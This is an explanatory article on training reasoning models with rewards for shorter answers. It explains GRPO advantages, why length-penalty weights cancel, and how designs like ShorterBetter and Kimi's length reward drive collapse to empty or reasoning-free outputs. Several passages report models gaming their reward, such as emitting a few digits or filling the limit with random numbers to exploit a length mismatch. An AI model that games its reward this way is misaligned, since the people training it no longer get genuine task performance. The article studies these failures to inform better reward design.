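# Rewarding short answers without checking correctness: why training collapses, and what a correctness term changes

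## Rewards for short answers and what they favour when correctness is left out

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. The working raises accuracy on mathematics, programming and other problems that take several steps. But each token (a word or piece of a word) takes computing time to produce, so developers often train models with an added reward for shorter responses. If that reward does not depend on whether the answer is right, or depends on it in the wrong place, response length and accuracy can both fall sharply during training, which researchers call collapse. Most experiments on collapse use small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

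### How training on checkable answers works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, then to imitate good responses to instructions. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model produces its own responses, a scoring rule or a second model gives each one a number (the reward), and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that mathematics and code allow an unusually strong signal, because a program can compare the final answer with the known solution or run the code against tests.

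In a typical step of such training, the model samples several responses to a problem, often eight or sixteen. A program extracts the final answer from each and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the better responses and lowers it in the worse ones, and the process repeats with new problems. The program never grades the chain of thought, so training shapes the reasoning only through the answers it leads to.

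This reward does not depend on length, so a correct answer earns the same after 50 tokens as after 2,000, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. In practice, responses grow. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a well-known open reasoning model, shows average response length rising during training, although the reward covered only accuracy and format. Smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs also write long responses. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured one with 1.5 billion parameters at about 5,000 tokens per problem on MATH500, a set of school competition problems, and about 16,000 on the 2024 AIME, a much harder contest.

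Long responses are expensive to generate. Arora and Zanette (2025) write in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* that attention computation grows with the square of the response length, while working memory grows in proportion to it. They add that a company may end up serving a model that produces such responses at a loss. Users also wait longer.

Some of the tokens in a response are "overthinking", meaning they do not make the answer more likely to be right. In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in each chain of thought where the model first reaches its answer. On MATH500, the first complete answer agreed with the final one in 95.78% of cases. Across six problem sets, roughly 40% of the reasoning came after the answer had settled, in wrong responses as much as in right ones. The obvious way to cut this excess is to add a length term, a part of the reward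 that depends on response length.

### GRPO and the advantage

Many of these experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It scores each response against the other responses to the same problem, which together form its group. If the responses in a group earn rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

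Every token in the response receives the same advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely, with a larger magnitude producing a larger change. If one of four responses is right and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

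If all four responses are wrong, their rewards are identical and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Software avoids this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator or by skipping the group. Either way, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient. The same is true when all the responses are right. Under a plain correctness reward, a model therefore learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong responses, and it learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

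### A reward for length alone

A simple reward that leaves out correctness is r = −b × L, where L is the number of tokens in the response and b is a positive weight. With b at 0.001, a right answer after 2,000 tokens of reasoning gets −2, while a 20-token answer without reasoning gets −0.02 whether it is right or wrong. The model can get the maximum reward, about 0, by immediately producing the marker that ends its response, which leaves the output empty.

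The average reward over many responses is −b times their average length, so for any positive b the best policy is to end at once on every problem. A correct 20-token answer gets a lower reward than an empty output because only length counts. Adding a correctness term c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, changes the optimum, because a longer response then earns a higher average reward whenever it raises the chance of being right by more than b times the number of extra tokens.

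An older result in reinforcement learning explains why a seemingly harmless penalty per token can do this. Reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner, has long produced unintended behaviour. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) retell the case of a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not punished for riding away, and rode in circles around the starting point. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which additions are safe. Each state s is assigned a number Φ(s), its potential, and each move from s to s′ earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the factor that discounts future rewards. An addition of this form never changes which behaviour is optimal, but any other form may, unless one assumes more about the task.

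For a language model, the state is the text so far. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sums the bonus over a whole response. The intermediate potentials cancel in pairs and the finished response has potential zero, so the total depends only on the prompt. All responses to one problem therefore get the same bonus, and their ranking does not change. A penalty of b per token does not cancel in this way. To express it as a potential, Φ would have to equal −b times the number of tokens written so far (with γ = 1), and the final move to potential zero would then add back the entire penalty, which an ordinary length penalty does not do.

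A length penalty changes the optimum, which is what a developer who wants shorter responses is after, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. But the rest of the reward has to ensure that the new optimum is still sensible.

### Why the penalty weight cancels

If the correctness term stays at 1 and b makes the length term tiny, correctness dominates in a group that mixes right and wrong responses, but not in a group whose responses are all wrong or all right. Even a very small b can therefore do harm in those uniform groups.

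Suppose every response in a group has the same correctness c, so that rᵢ = c − b × Lᵢ. The mean reward is c − b × (mean length). Subtracting it removes c and leaves −b × (Lᵢ − mean length). The standard deviation of the rewards is b times the standard deviation of the lengths. Divide one by the other and b disappears:

Aᵢ = −(Lᵢ − mean length) / (standard deviation of the lengths)

For example, three wrong responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens have a mean length of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 81.6.

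| Weight b | Rewards | Standard deviation of rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1, −2, −3 | 0.816 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.000001 | −0.0001, −0.0002, −0.0003 | 0.0000816 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |

A weight ten thousand times smaller gives the same update. The exact figures depend on how one computes the standard deviation, a choice that *OR Else* (2026) also points out. Dividing by two instead of three in the variance gives +1, 0 and −1, and b still cancels.

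Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the spread of the lengths. Wrong responses of 100, 101 and 102 tokens also get advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, although a difference of one token means nothing. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the same effect with noisy rewards, where the division magnifies very small differences to values of order one. However, with the standard deviation used in the table, no advantage in a group of G responses can exceed √(G − 1), which is about 3.9 for sixteen responses.

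Chang and colleagues derive the cancellation for all-correct groups, including the tiny constant in the denominator. The cancellation holds as long as b times the spread in lengths is much larger than that constant. If the constant is one millionth, a weight of one millionth in the example above still gives an advantage of 1.21 instead of 1.22. At a weight of one hundred-millionth, the advantage drops to about 0.55.

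When every response in a group is correct, rewarding the shortest need not do harm, because it is still correct. In an all-wrong group, the length term pushes the model towards shorter wrong answers. The model would learn nothing from such a group without the length term, but with it the push is about as strong as the ones that teach correctness in other groups. All-wrong groups come mostly from hard problems. If a model solves a problem one time in ten and samples eight independent responses, all eight are wrong 43% of the time, compared with 0.4% if it solves the problem half the time. So the pressure to shorten is least restrained by correctness on the problems that probably need the most reasoning.

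The weight b matters in groups that contain both right and wrong responses. If one right response of 300 tokens is added to the three wrong ones and b is 0.001, the gap in advantage between the shortest and longest wrong responses shrinks from 2.45 to about 0.5, because the difference between right and wrong now accounts for most of the standard deviation. With b at one millionth, the gap almost disappears. The weight therefore has some effect over a whole training run, as Chang and colleagues saw in their GRPO runs, where lowering it from 0.0005 to 0.0002 gave 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller cut in length.

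The division causes this problem. Arora and Zanette subtract the mean of the other responses' rewards from each reward without dividing the result, so in their method a small weight has a small effect on the update. Some variants of GRPO also drop the division, but their updates are noisier.

### What can slow the drift

Two ordinary parts of the training counter the pull towards empty answers. One is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the model in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the standard version of GRPO puts this penalty directly in the loss, outside the division by the standard deviation. Shrinking b therefore does not strengthen the penalty relative to the advantages in all-wrong groups, because both stay the same size.

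The effect of the penalty for departing from the reference model depends on its weight. In the gradient given in *DeepSeekMath*, the push on each token is the advantage plus the penalty weight times (p_ref / p − 1), where p_ref and p are the token's probabilities under the reference model and the current one. *ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) sets the weight to 0.001. If training has made a token more likely, such as an end marker after a few words, p_ref / p is below 1 and the penalty pushes back by at most 0.001, against an advantage of about 1. If training has made a token less likely, the penalty pushes back harder, but it matches an advantage of 1.22 only once the reference model gives the token about 1,200 times the probability that the current model does. A weight of 0.001 therefore restrains training only slightly. A larger weight would keep the model closer to where it started,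 but would also resist the shortening that the developer wants.

The other is a format reward. *DeepSeek-R1* describes one with the same weight as the accuracy reward, and Lee and colleagues give 1 point if the response contains valid tags around the reasoning and a box around the answer. An empty output loses that point, so the format reward rules out the very shortest responses. It does not protect reasoning, because a response with nothing between the tags and a guess in the box can still pass such a check. Once every response in a group has the right format, they all earn the same point, and subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it. Several of Lee and colleagues' runs collapsed even though they included the format reward.

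### Three end states, and two meanings of "underthinking"

Training that shortens responses too far can have three outcomes. The model may output nothing or almost nothing, and so solve no problems. It may answer without reasoning, and still get right the problems that don't require reasoning. Or it may reason too briefly, and solve easy problems but fail hard ones.

This last state is the hardest to notice, since an average over mostly easy problems hides it. It can also arise when the reward still includes correctness. Liu and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit on response length and counted any response over the limit as wrong. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 77.7% on MATH500 and from 28.9% to 19.2% on AIME, where the loss was a third of the original accuracy.

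Many authors would call reasoning of that kind "underthinking", but the word has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for reasoning that is abnormally short, or absent, when the problem needs it. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use it when a model keeps dropping promising lines of reasoning before following them through, and *SmartSwitch* (2025) uses it the same way. Underthinking in this second sense makes responses longer. In the models that Wang and colleagues studied, wrong responses used on average 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of thought far more often. In one example, the model found a workable approach within its first 411 tokens, abandoned it, wrote about 7,270 more tokens and finished with a guess.

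Rewarding short answers risks causing underthinking, which here means that the model stops reasoning too early on a problem it could otherwise solve. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), a test that scores models on both overthinking and underthinking, found that existing methods for making reasoning more efficient reduce overthinking but often make underthinking worse.

### Where correctness can enter

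Liu and colleagues write most length rewards as a correctness term plus a length term multiplied by a control variable that determines how the length term applies. Across the wider literature, correctness appears in four places, and a group in which every answer is wrong is a good test of each.

1. As its own reward term. The simplest case is c − b × L. Another, from a method called L1, pays for correctness and subtracts a multiple of the distance between the response's length and a length that the user asked for. This moves the optimum away from the empty output. In an all-wrong group, however, c is 0 for every response, and differences in length decide the advantages as if there were no correctness term.

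2. As a condition on the length term. Arora and Zanette pay a right response 1 − α × f(L), where f rises with length but stays between 0 and 1 and α is below 1. A wrong response earns 0. The longest right answer still beats any wrong one, and an all-wrong group has nothing to rank. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) points to a side effect in mixed groups: the wrong responses, with their zeros, drag down the baseline against which GRPO compares the lengths of right responses, so that the penalty on right responses comes out larger than intended.

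3. In the choice of length target. The reward may penalise distance from a target length, and the correct responses may set that target. Yi and colleagues use the length of the shortest correct response in the group. They need a fallback for groups with no correct response, and they chose the group's average length, which favours neither long nor short responses.

4. As a switch for when length pressure applies. Lee and colleagues propose a control loop that eases the pressure when accuracy drops. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) decides question by question: the reward subtracts a length term where shorter responses have been more accurate, adds one where longer responses have, and has no length term where the two do equally well. On a question that the model fails at any length, the length pressure is therefore off. Chang and colleagues get a similar effect from DAPO, a variant of GRPO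 that discards groups whose responses are all right or all wrong and so never trains on a group that differs in length alone.

A single method can use several of these at once. Yi and colleagues include correctness both as a reward term and in the target, so a developer who removes it from one may leave it in the other.

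## ShorterBetter: the same method with correctness removed in three ways

ShorterBetter uses correctness both as a reward term and in setting the length target, so Yi and colleagues could remove it from one without removing it from the other. Training quickly collapsed when they removed correctness from both places, but continued when they removed only the reward term. A third possibility is to keep correctness in both places but change the target for groups in which every answer is wrong. Working through this design on paper shows how much those groups matter.

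### The method

Yi and colleagues presented ShorterBetter at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. They wanted a model to find a suitable length for each problem without a token budget from the user. The model samples a group of responses, and the length of the shortest correct one becomes the target, which they call the sample optimal length. If no response is correct, the target is the group's average length. A response of ℓ tokens earns

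r = α × c − β × |ℓ − sample optimal length|

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The vertical bars mean that the penalty applies in both directions, so a response shorter than the target also loses reward.

In the main runs, α is 2, β is 0.001 and each group has eight responses. A correct answer adds 2 points to the reward, and every 1,000 tokens of distance from the target length subtracts 1, so a correct response more than 2,000 tokens above the target gets a lower reward than a wrong response of exactly the target length. Yi and colleagues report that a larger β shortens responses faster but can hurt accuracy, while a larger α stabilizes accuracy after the initial rapid shortening. They add the two terms instead of multiplying them so that the length penalty applies equally to correct and wrong responses.

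That choice also helps long correct responses. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works through a group with correct responses of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens and wrong ones of 2,800, 3,200 and 3,800. Under Arora and Zanette's reward, which gives every wrong response 0, the length penalty lowers the advantage of the 4,000-token correct response from 1 to −0.17, so training discourages a valid solution. ShorterBetter's reward also gives that response 0, but the wrong responses lose 0.8 to 1.8 points for their length, which lowers the group's mean to −0.05. The 4,000-token response then has an advantage of about +0.04, a small margin that depends on α. With α at 1, the response would get −1, less than the wrong 2,800-token response, and its advantage would be −0.46.

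### Results of the full method

Yi and colleagues trained two models. The larger, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, has 7 billion parameters and had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They trained it for 200 steps on DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 mathematics problems ranging from high-school exercises to olympiad questions, and cut off responses at 5,000 tokens. The median response length fell to about 1,000 tokens within the first 100 steps.

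| Benchmark | Content | Accuracy before and after | Average tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | contest mathematics | 36.7% → 53.3% | 11,382 → 5,288 |
| AMC | contest mathematics | 66.3% → 75.9% | 7,414 → 2,580 |
| Olympiad | olympiad problems | 52.0% → 50.7% | 7,762 → 3,410 |
| Minerva | quantitative problems | 40.8% → 44.1% | 5,034 → 1,341 |
| MathQA | mathematical word problems | 83.3% → 85.4% | 3,442 → 980 |
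| MMLU | questions across many subjects | 66.3% → 68.6% | 1,528 → 567 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | general reasoning | 68.3% → 63.1% | 2,126 → 535 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 50.6% → 49.5% | 8,683 → 5,228 |
| MBPP | programming | 65.9% → 63.2% | 2,928 → 1,055 |
| HumanEval | programming | 85.4% → 79.9% | 3,841 → 1,318 |

Responses became 40% to 75% shorter. The AIME gain is the largest in the table but also the least certain, since it is a rise from 11 to 16 correct answers out of 30, with one attempt per problem. Chance can easily produce a gap of five problems. The original model also averaged 11,382 tokens on AIME against a testing limit of 16,000, so some of its responses were probably cut off before reaching an answer. Shortening the reasoning would then raise the score just by letting more responses finish.

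With the full method, accuracy fell on five of the ten benchmarks, including all three for programming. The largest losses were 5.5 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.2 on BIG-Bench Hard, both very different from the mathematics in the training set. None of the losses in the table resembles a collapse.

### Two ablations and a hypothetical third design

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. Yi and colleagues ran two:

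- The always-shortest version has no correctness term, and its target is the shortest response in the group, right or wrong. Training quickly collapsed, with both length and accuracy heading to zero.
- The target-only version sets α to 0 and leaves the target as it was, so correctness affects the reward only by deciding which response sets the target. Accuracy fluctuated more, but training continued, and after 150 steps the responses even grew longer.

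A hypothetical third design, partly-shortest, keeps the correctness term and differs from the full method only when every response in a group is wrong. In that case, the target is the length of the shortest response instead of the average length. Comparing this design with the full method would isolate the effect of the fallback target.

The evidence for the two ablations is training curves from what appear to be single runs. The paper gives no benchmark scores for the ablated models and prints none of their responses. Training accuracy is noisy because each step draws different problems. Yi and colleagues used 64 problems per step for their 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the draw alone could shift accuracy by as much as six points in a typical step. Some of the target-only version's swings may be only this noise, but a fall to zero is too large to be explained by it. Still, single runs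 do not show how often such training collapses, or whether a different random seed would have delayed it.

Yi and colleagues summarize the result on their conference poster by warning that naively using the shortest response's length as the target makes training unstable. The two ablations differ only in their target, so comparing them supports this interpretation.

### One group of responses under each design

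Suppose a group contains a wrong response of 1,000 tokens, correct ones of 2,000 and 3,000, and a wrong one of 5,000. The table gives each response's reward, with its advantage in brackets.

| Design | 1,000, wrong | 2,000, correct | 3,000, correct | 5,000, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −1 (−0.39) | 2 (+1.17) | 1 (+0.65) | −3 (−1.43) |
| Partly-shortest | −1 (−0.39) | 2 (+1.17) | 1 (+0.65) | −3 (−1.43) |
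| Target-only | −1 (+0.23) | 0 (+1.15) | −1 (+0.23) | −3 (−1.61) |
| Always-shortest | 0 (+1.18) | −1 (+0.51) | −2 (−0.17) | −4 (−1.52) |

The full method reinforces both correct responses and discourages both wrong ones. Under the always-shortest design, the wrong 1,000-token response gets the strongest reinforcement and the correct 3,000-token one gets a negative advantage. The target-only design still ranks the shortest correct response first, but it gives the short wrong response and the long correct one the same reward because both are 1,000 tokens from the target.

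The partly-shortest rewards are identical to those of the full method, and they would be in any group with at least one correct answer. The two designs separate only when every answer is wrong. Here are the same four lengths with no correct response among them:

| Target | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 2,750 tokens (full method, target-only) | −1.75 (−0.63) | −0.75 (+0.63) | −0.25 (+1.26) | −2.25 (−1.26) |
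| Shortest, 1,000 tokens (always-shortest, partly-shortest) | 0 (+1.18) | −1 (+0.51) | −2 (−0.17) | −4 (−1.52) |

When the target is the average length, the 3,000-token response scores highest because it is closest to that average, and the shortest and longest responses score lower. If the target is the length of the shortest response, shorter responses always rank higher. When all four responses are correct, every design ranks them from shortest to longest, and a correctness term only adds the same 2 points to each.

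### Why the always-shortest target amounts to a plain length penalty

The always-shortest reward looks as though it holds the model to a target, but under GRPO the target drops out. No response is shorter than the shortest one in its group, so the distance |ℓᵢ − ℓ_min| is just ℓᵢ − ℓ_min, and the reward is

rᵢ = −β × ℓᵢ + β × ℓ_min

The second part is the same for every response in the group, so subtracting the group's mean reward removes it, and it does not affect the standard deviation. This leaves the same advantage as under r = −b × L, the reward for length alone, and the penalty weight again cancels. The always-shortest run was therefore equivalent to training with a pure length reward, and the model moved towards that reward's optimum, an empty output.

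The same algebra holds for the partly-shortest design when every answer in a group is wrong. In mixed groups, that design is better protected than an ordinary reward of correctness minus length, because it penalizes a wrong response that is shorter than the shortest correct one. In all-wrong groups it loses that protection, and the two rewards give exactly the same advantages.

### How a few all-wrong groups can spread

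At the start of training, the partly-shortest reward would match the full method on every problem that the model solves at least once in eight attempts. On the other problems, where all eight attempts are wrong, the update would make shorter responses more likely. The model uses most of the same parameters for both kinds of problem, so its responses to problems it can solve would probably get somewhat shorter too. If a few of those problems need the reasoning that was lost, the model would solve them less often, and more groups of eight attempts would be all wrong.

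The share of all-wrong groups rises steeply as the success rate falls. With eight independent responses per problem, all eight are wrong in about 6% of groups at a success rate of 30%, 17% at 20%, and 66% at 5%. When a group has no correct response, training rewards short responses instead of correct ones, with advantages of about the same size. Responses then get shorter, the success rate drops again, and the next all-wrong group has a shorter minimum length and therefore a shorter target.

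The falling target is more a symptom of the drift than its cause. Because the minimum cancels, a target of 300 tokens pushes no harder than one of 3,000. The drift continues because the shortest response in a group always ranks first, whatever its length. The correctness term cannot stop it either, because it acts only in groups with both correct and incorrect responses. Once no such groups remain, the term has no effect unless a short answer happens to be correct.

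The always-shortest version favours short responses in every group from the first step, so accuracy doesn't have to fall first. How soon the partly-shortest design would follow depends on how many groups are all wrong at the start. There were probably many with the 7B model and its 5,000-token cap, because the original model averages more than 7,000 tokens on contest problems, and a response cut off by the cap normally has no final answer and counts as wrong. Training the partly-shortest design and tracking the share of all-wrong groups would be the most direct test of this account.

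### Were the outputs literally empty?

Yi and colleagues write that length and accuracy both converged to zero in the always-shortest run, but they give no final token counts. On a curve that starts in the thousands of tokens, a 10-token response looks the same as an empty one. Accuracy is a better clue, because a model that skips its reasoning and states an answer can still get some easy problems right. Accuracy near zero suggests that most responses, even if not empty, no longer contained a usable answer.

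Other documented collapses did not reach empty outputs. The closest case is in *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025), a study of training very small models, where responses sometimes shrank to just 10 tokens. In one run with DeepSeek-R1-style rewards, the reward for giving an integer rose sharply as length fell, and the model seemed to be learning to write only a few digits. Lee and colleagues count a run as collapsed well before that point, and their collapsed models still averaged about 590 to 1,450 tokens.

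Length can also approach zero without any length penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model trained with ordinary GRPO to answer questions about sound. After a short plateau, its responses shrank almost to nothing, because terse answers with no reasoning earned as much outcome reward as anything else it tried. Those responses still contained answers, so a length curve that falls almost to zero may mean either empty outputs or answers without reasoning. Telling them apart requires the accuracy curve or the responses themselves.

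A pure length reward can even leave a model at its maximum length. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a blog post, reports a run in which the reward was in effect 20 minus the length of the response. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct ended up filling its limit of 256 tokens with random numbers, probably because the reward counted characters while the limit counted tokens. Qwen models use one token per digit, whereas a token of English usually covers several characters, so 256 tokens of digits contain fewer characters than 256 tokens of English. Once all eight responses had the same length, every advantage was zero and learning stopped. Under GRPO, a length-only reward stops changing the model only when the responses have equal lengths, which can happen even when they are long.

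### Why training survives with α at zero

The target-only version gives no reward for correctness, yet the model did not collapse. This is partly because the shortest correct response in a mixed group has exactly the target length. It receives no penalty, so no other response can score higher. Its advantage is therefore positive, and training reinforces it, unless all the responses in the group have the same length.

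Wrong responses also tend to be long. Yi and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of 150 problems from the original 7B model. Among the problems it solved only some of the time, wrong responses were on average 5,910 tokens longer than correct ones. A penalty for distance from the shortest correct response therefore falls mostly on wrong answers, at least early on. The 5,000-token cap in training must have narrowed that gap, and it narrows further as all responses approach the target length. By then, a wrong response near that length gets almost as much reward as a correct one. This may be why accuracy fluctuated more than under the full method.

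The target also counteracts over-shortening. If the model has become too brief, a group might contain wrong responses of 300, 400 and 500 tokens and a correct one of 900. With α at 0, the target is 900 and the rewards are −0.6, −0.5, −0.4 and 0. The correct response gets an advantage of +1.65 and the 300-token one gets −0.99, which pushes length up. The always-shortest design gives these four responses the same advantages with the signs reversed, so its target keeps falling even when short answers stop being correct, whereas a target that depends on correct responses rises. The growth in length after step 150 fits this account, although nothing in the paper confirms that it was the cause.

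The correction needs at least one correct response in the group. Without one, everything depends on the fallback.

### Is the average a neutral fallback?

The group average is an exactly neutral target for all-wrong groups only when the lengths spread evenly around their mean. Otherwise, it pushes towards either shorter or longer responses.

The push on length is the average, across the group, of each response's advantage multiplied by its length minus the group's mean length. A negative value means that the update favours shorter responses. For the all-wrong group of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, the shortest target gives −1,479 and the average target gives −474. The average target therefore still favours shorter responses, about a third as strongly. This is because the 5,000-token response, at 2,250 tokens above the mean, gets the largest penalty, and the penalties on the short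 responses do not offset it. In general, the average target favours shortening when the squared distances from the mean add up to more for the longer-than-average responses than for the shorter ones. Here the sums are about 5.1 million and 3.6 million.

When most responses are close to the maximum length, the effect reverses. If seven responses hit the 5,000-token cap and one wrong response has 1,000 tokens, the average is 4,500. The short response is then 3,500 tokens off target and gets an advantage of −2.65, while the others get +0.38 each. With the shortest response as the target, the short one would get +2.65 and the others −0.38. Groups like this were probably frequent in the first steps of training, when long attempts at hard problems kept hitting the cap. In those groups, the average target penalized short responses just as strongly as the shortest target would have rewarded them.

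The GRPO loss that Yi and colleagues print averages each response's contribution over its tokens, so for the same advantage, each token in a 5,000-token response gets a fifth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response. If we account for this by dividing each advantage by the response's length before measuring the push, the average target in the group of four switches to slightly favouring longer responses, about a seventh as strongly as the shortest target favours short ones. Some versions of GRPO average over all the tokens in a batch instead, and for them the original figure of a third still applies.

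The average is therefore only roughly neutral, and its length bias changes with the spread of lengths and the details of the loss. That was good enough for the full method over 200 steps, but it is uncertain whether it would be for longer, since some of the runs that Lee and colleagues saw collapse still looked healthy at step 400. A fallback with no length bias would give all-wrong groups no length term, as rewards that apply length pressure only to correct responses do. Yi and colleagues do not report a run with that change.

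## Kimi's length reward applied from the start of training

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You're Right*, tested a reward that ignores length when every answer in a group is wrong. They arrived at it after trying the length reward of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi's reward includes correctness, and at ordinary weights a wrong answer can never score higher than a right answer to the same problem. Even so, when Yuan and colleagues applied it from the first training step, responses shrank to between 8 and 33 tokens.

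### The formula and the advice that came with it

The Kimi team describes the reward in *Kimi k1.5* (2025). It depends on where a response falls between the shortest and the longest in its group:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

A correct response gets a length reward of λ, which falls from +0.5 for the shortest response in the group to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response gets the lower of λ and 0, so it receives no penalty if its length is at or below the midpoint between the shortest and longest, and a penalty of up to 0.5 if it is longer. If all the responses have the same length, the length reward is zero. The team multiplies the length reward by an unstated weight and adds it to a correctness reward of 1 or 0.

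Because λ measures relative position, it discards the size of the spread in lengths, just as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does.

In preliminary experiments, the Kimi team found that the length penalty could slow the early part of training. They recommend training without it at first, then applying it at a constant strength for the rest of the run. They also used it in a separate later stage, together with a much lower limit on response length, to make a short-answer version of the model. That version scored 60.8% on the 2024 AIME with an average of 3,272 tokens, while the long-reasoning version scored 77.5%. The scores were closer on the easier MATH500, where the short-answer version got 94.6% and the long-reasoning version got 96.2%.

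The team mentions slower training but no collapse. Three differences from Yuan and colleagues' set-up may explain the lack of collapse. Kimi's algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation, so a small weight on length stays small. The model had also learned from examples of long reasoning before reinforcement learning began. The team also removed any question whose answer a model could guess within eight attempts without reasoning, so a short guess seldom earned the correctness reward.

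### Four runs that collapsed

Yuan and colleagues first tried the reward on knights-and-knaves puzzles. In each puzzle, two to eight people each either always tell the truth or always lie, and the solver has to work out which from their statements. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters and no special training in long reasoning, and sampled eight responses per puzzle. They tried weighting the reward by 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. They report that when the reward was applied from the start, responses rapidly collapsed to very short lengths, while accuracy became unstable or fell.

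The preprint *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the final figures for a weight of 1 and also covers three open-source set-ups for mathematics. DeepScaleR starts from the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the other two start from Qwen2.5-7B. The published version replaces these runs with ones that add Kimi's reward only after ordinary training. Each cell below gives average accuracy and average response length at the end of training.

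| Training set-up | No length reward | Kimi's reward from the start | Kimi's reward added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 79%, 2,632 tokens | 9%, 33 tokens | 82%, 763 tokens |
| DeepScaleR | 47.2%, 3,072 tokens | 0%, 9 tokens | 46.8%, 1,678 tokens |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.0%, 840 tokens | 0%, 8 tokens | 43.3%, 621 tokens |
| SimpleRL-Reason | 42.2%, 791 tokens | 0.1%, 9 tokens | 42.8%, 601 tokens |

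The collapse came early in the SimpleRL-Reason run. Responses averaged 19 tokens over all of training, so if they started at several hundred tokens, nearly all of the shortening must have happened in the first few percent of the steps.

The puzzle run ended with higher accuracy than the mathematics runs, averaging 9% across the seven puzzle sizes, where random guessing would average 7%. Its accuracy was 21% on two-person puzzles, 16% on three-person ones and 13% on four-person ones, compared with 25%, 12.5% and 6.3% for guessing. It then scored 8%, 1%, 2% and 3% as the number of people rose from five to eight. Thirty-three tokens are about enough to list who is lying, so the model was probably stating answers without reasoning. In the mathematics runs, 8 or 9 tokens hardly left room for an answer in the required format, and accuracy was zero or close to it. An early version of the preprint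 also tested a cosine-shaped length reward, which ended with responses of 1 to 7 tokens and no correct answers.

### What the formula does in each kind of group

The formula suggests where the pressure came from, although Yuan and colleagues did not break down their results by kind of group. With a weight of 1, the longest correct response in a mixed group still earns at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and no wrong response earns more than 0. Correct responses in such a group would score higher than wrong ones at any weight below 2.

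When every answer in a group is wrong, the reward depends only on length. The table shows Kimi's reward for the four lengths from the ShorterBetter example, with GRPO advantages in brackets.

| Group | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 3,000 correct | 0 (−0.61) | 1.25 (+1.14) | 1 (+0.79) | −0.5 (−1.31) |
| None correct | 0 (+0.58) | 0 (+0.58) | 0 (+0.58) | −0.5 (−1.73) |

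When no response is correct, training reinforces the three shorter ones equally and discourages the longest. The push on length, measured as for ShorterBetter, is slightly weaker than when the shortest response always ranks first (−1,299 instead of −1,479). But once the model stops writing 5,000-token responses, the longest has 3,000 tokens, so the midpoint drops from 3,000 to 2,000 and the 3,000-token response is penalized. Responses keep getting shorter, much as they do with the always-shortest target, and under GRPO a smaller weight on the length reward does not weaken this effect in these groups.

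Groups in which every answer is wrong are most common when the model is still bad at the task, so the same reward can depend mostly on length in the first steps and mostly on correctness later.

For the puzzles, Yuan and colleagues used REINFORCE++, which compares each response with the whole batch instead of its own group. Correct answers to other puzzles can then push all the wrong ones below average, but the long wrong ones are still discouraged most. In the mathematics runs, a correct answer earned 3 points, a wrong answer in the right format −0.5, and a response in the wrong format −3. This protects correctness even better in mixed groups, but if every response in a group breaks the format, they all earn −3 and their ranking again depends only on length.

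### Why the model did not recover

Yuan and colleagues attribute the damage partly to lost exploration. A long correct response would still get a higher reward than any wrong one, but once the model stops writing long responses, there are none to reinforce.

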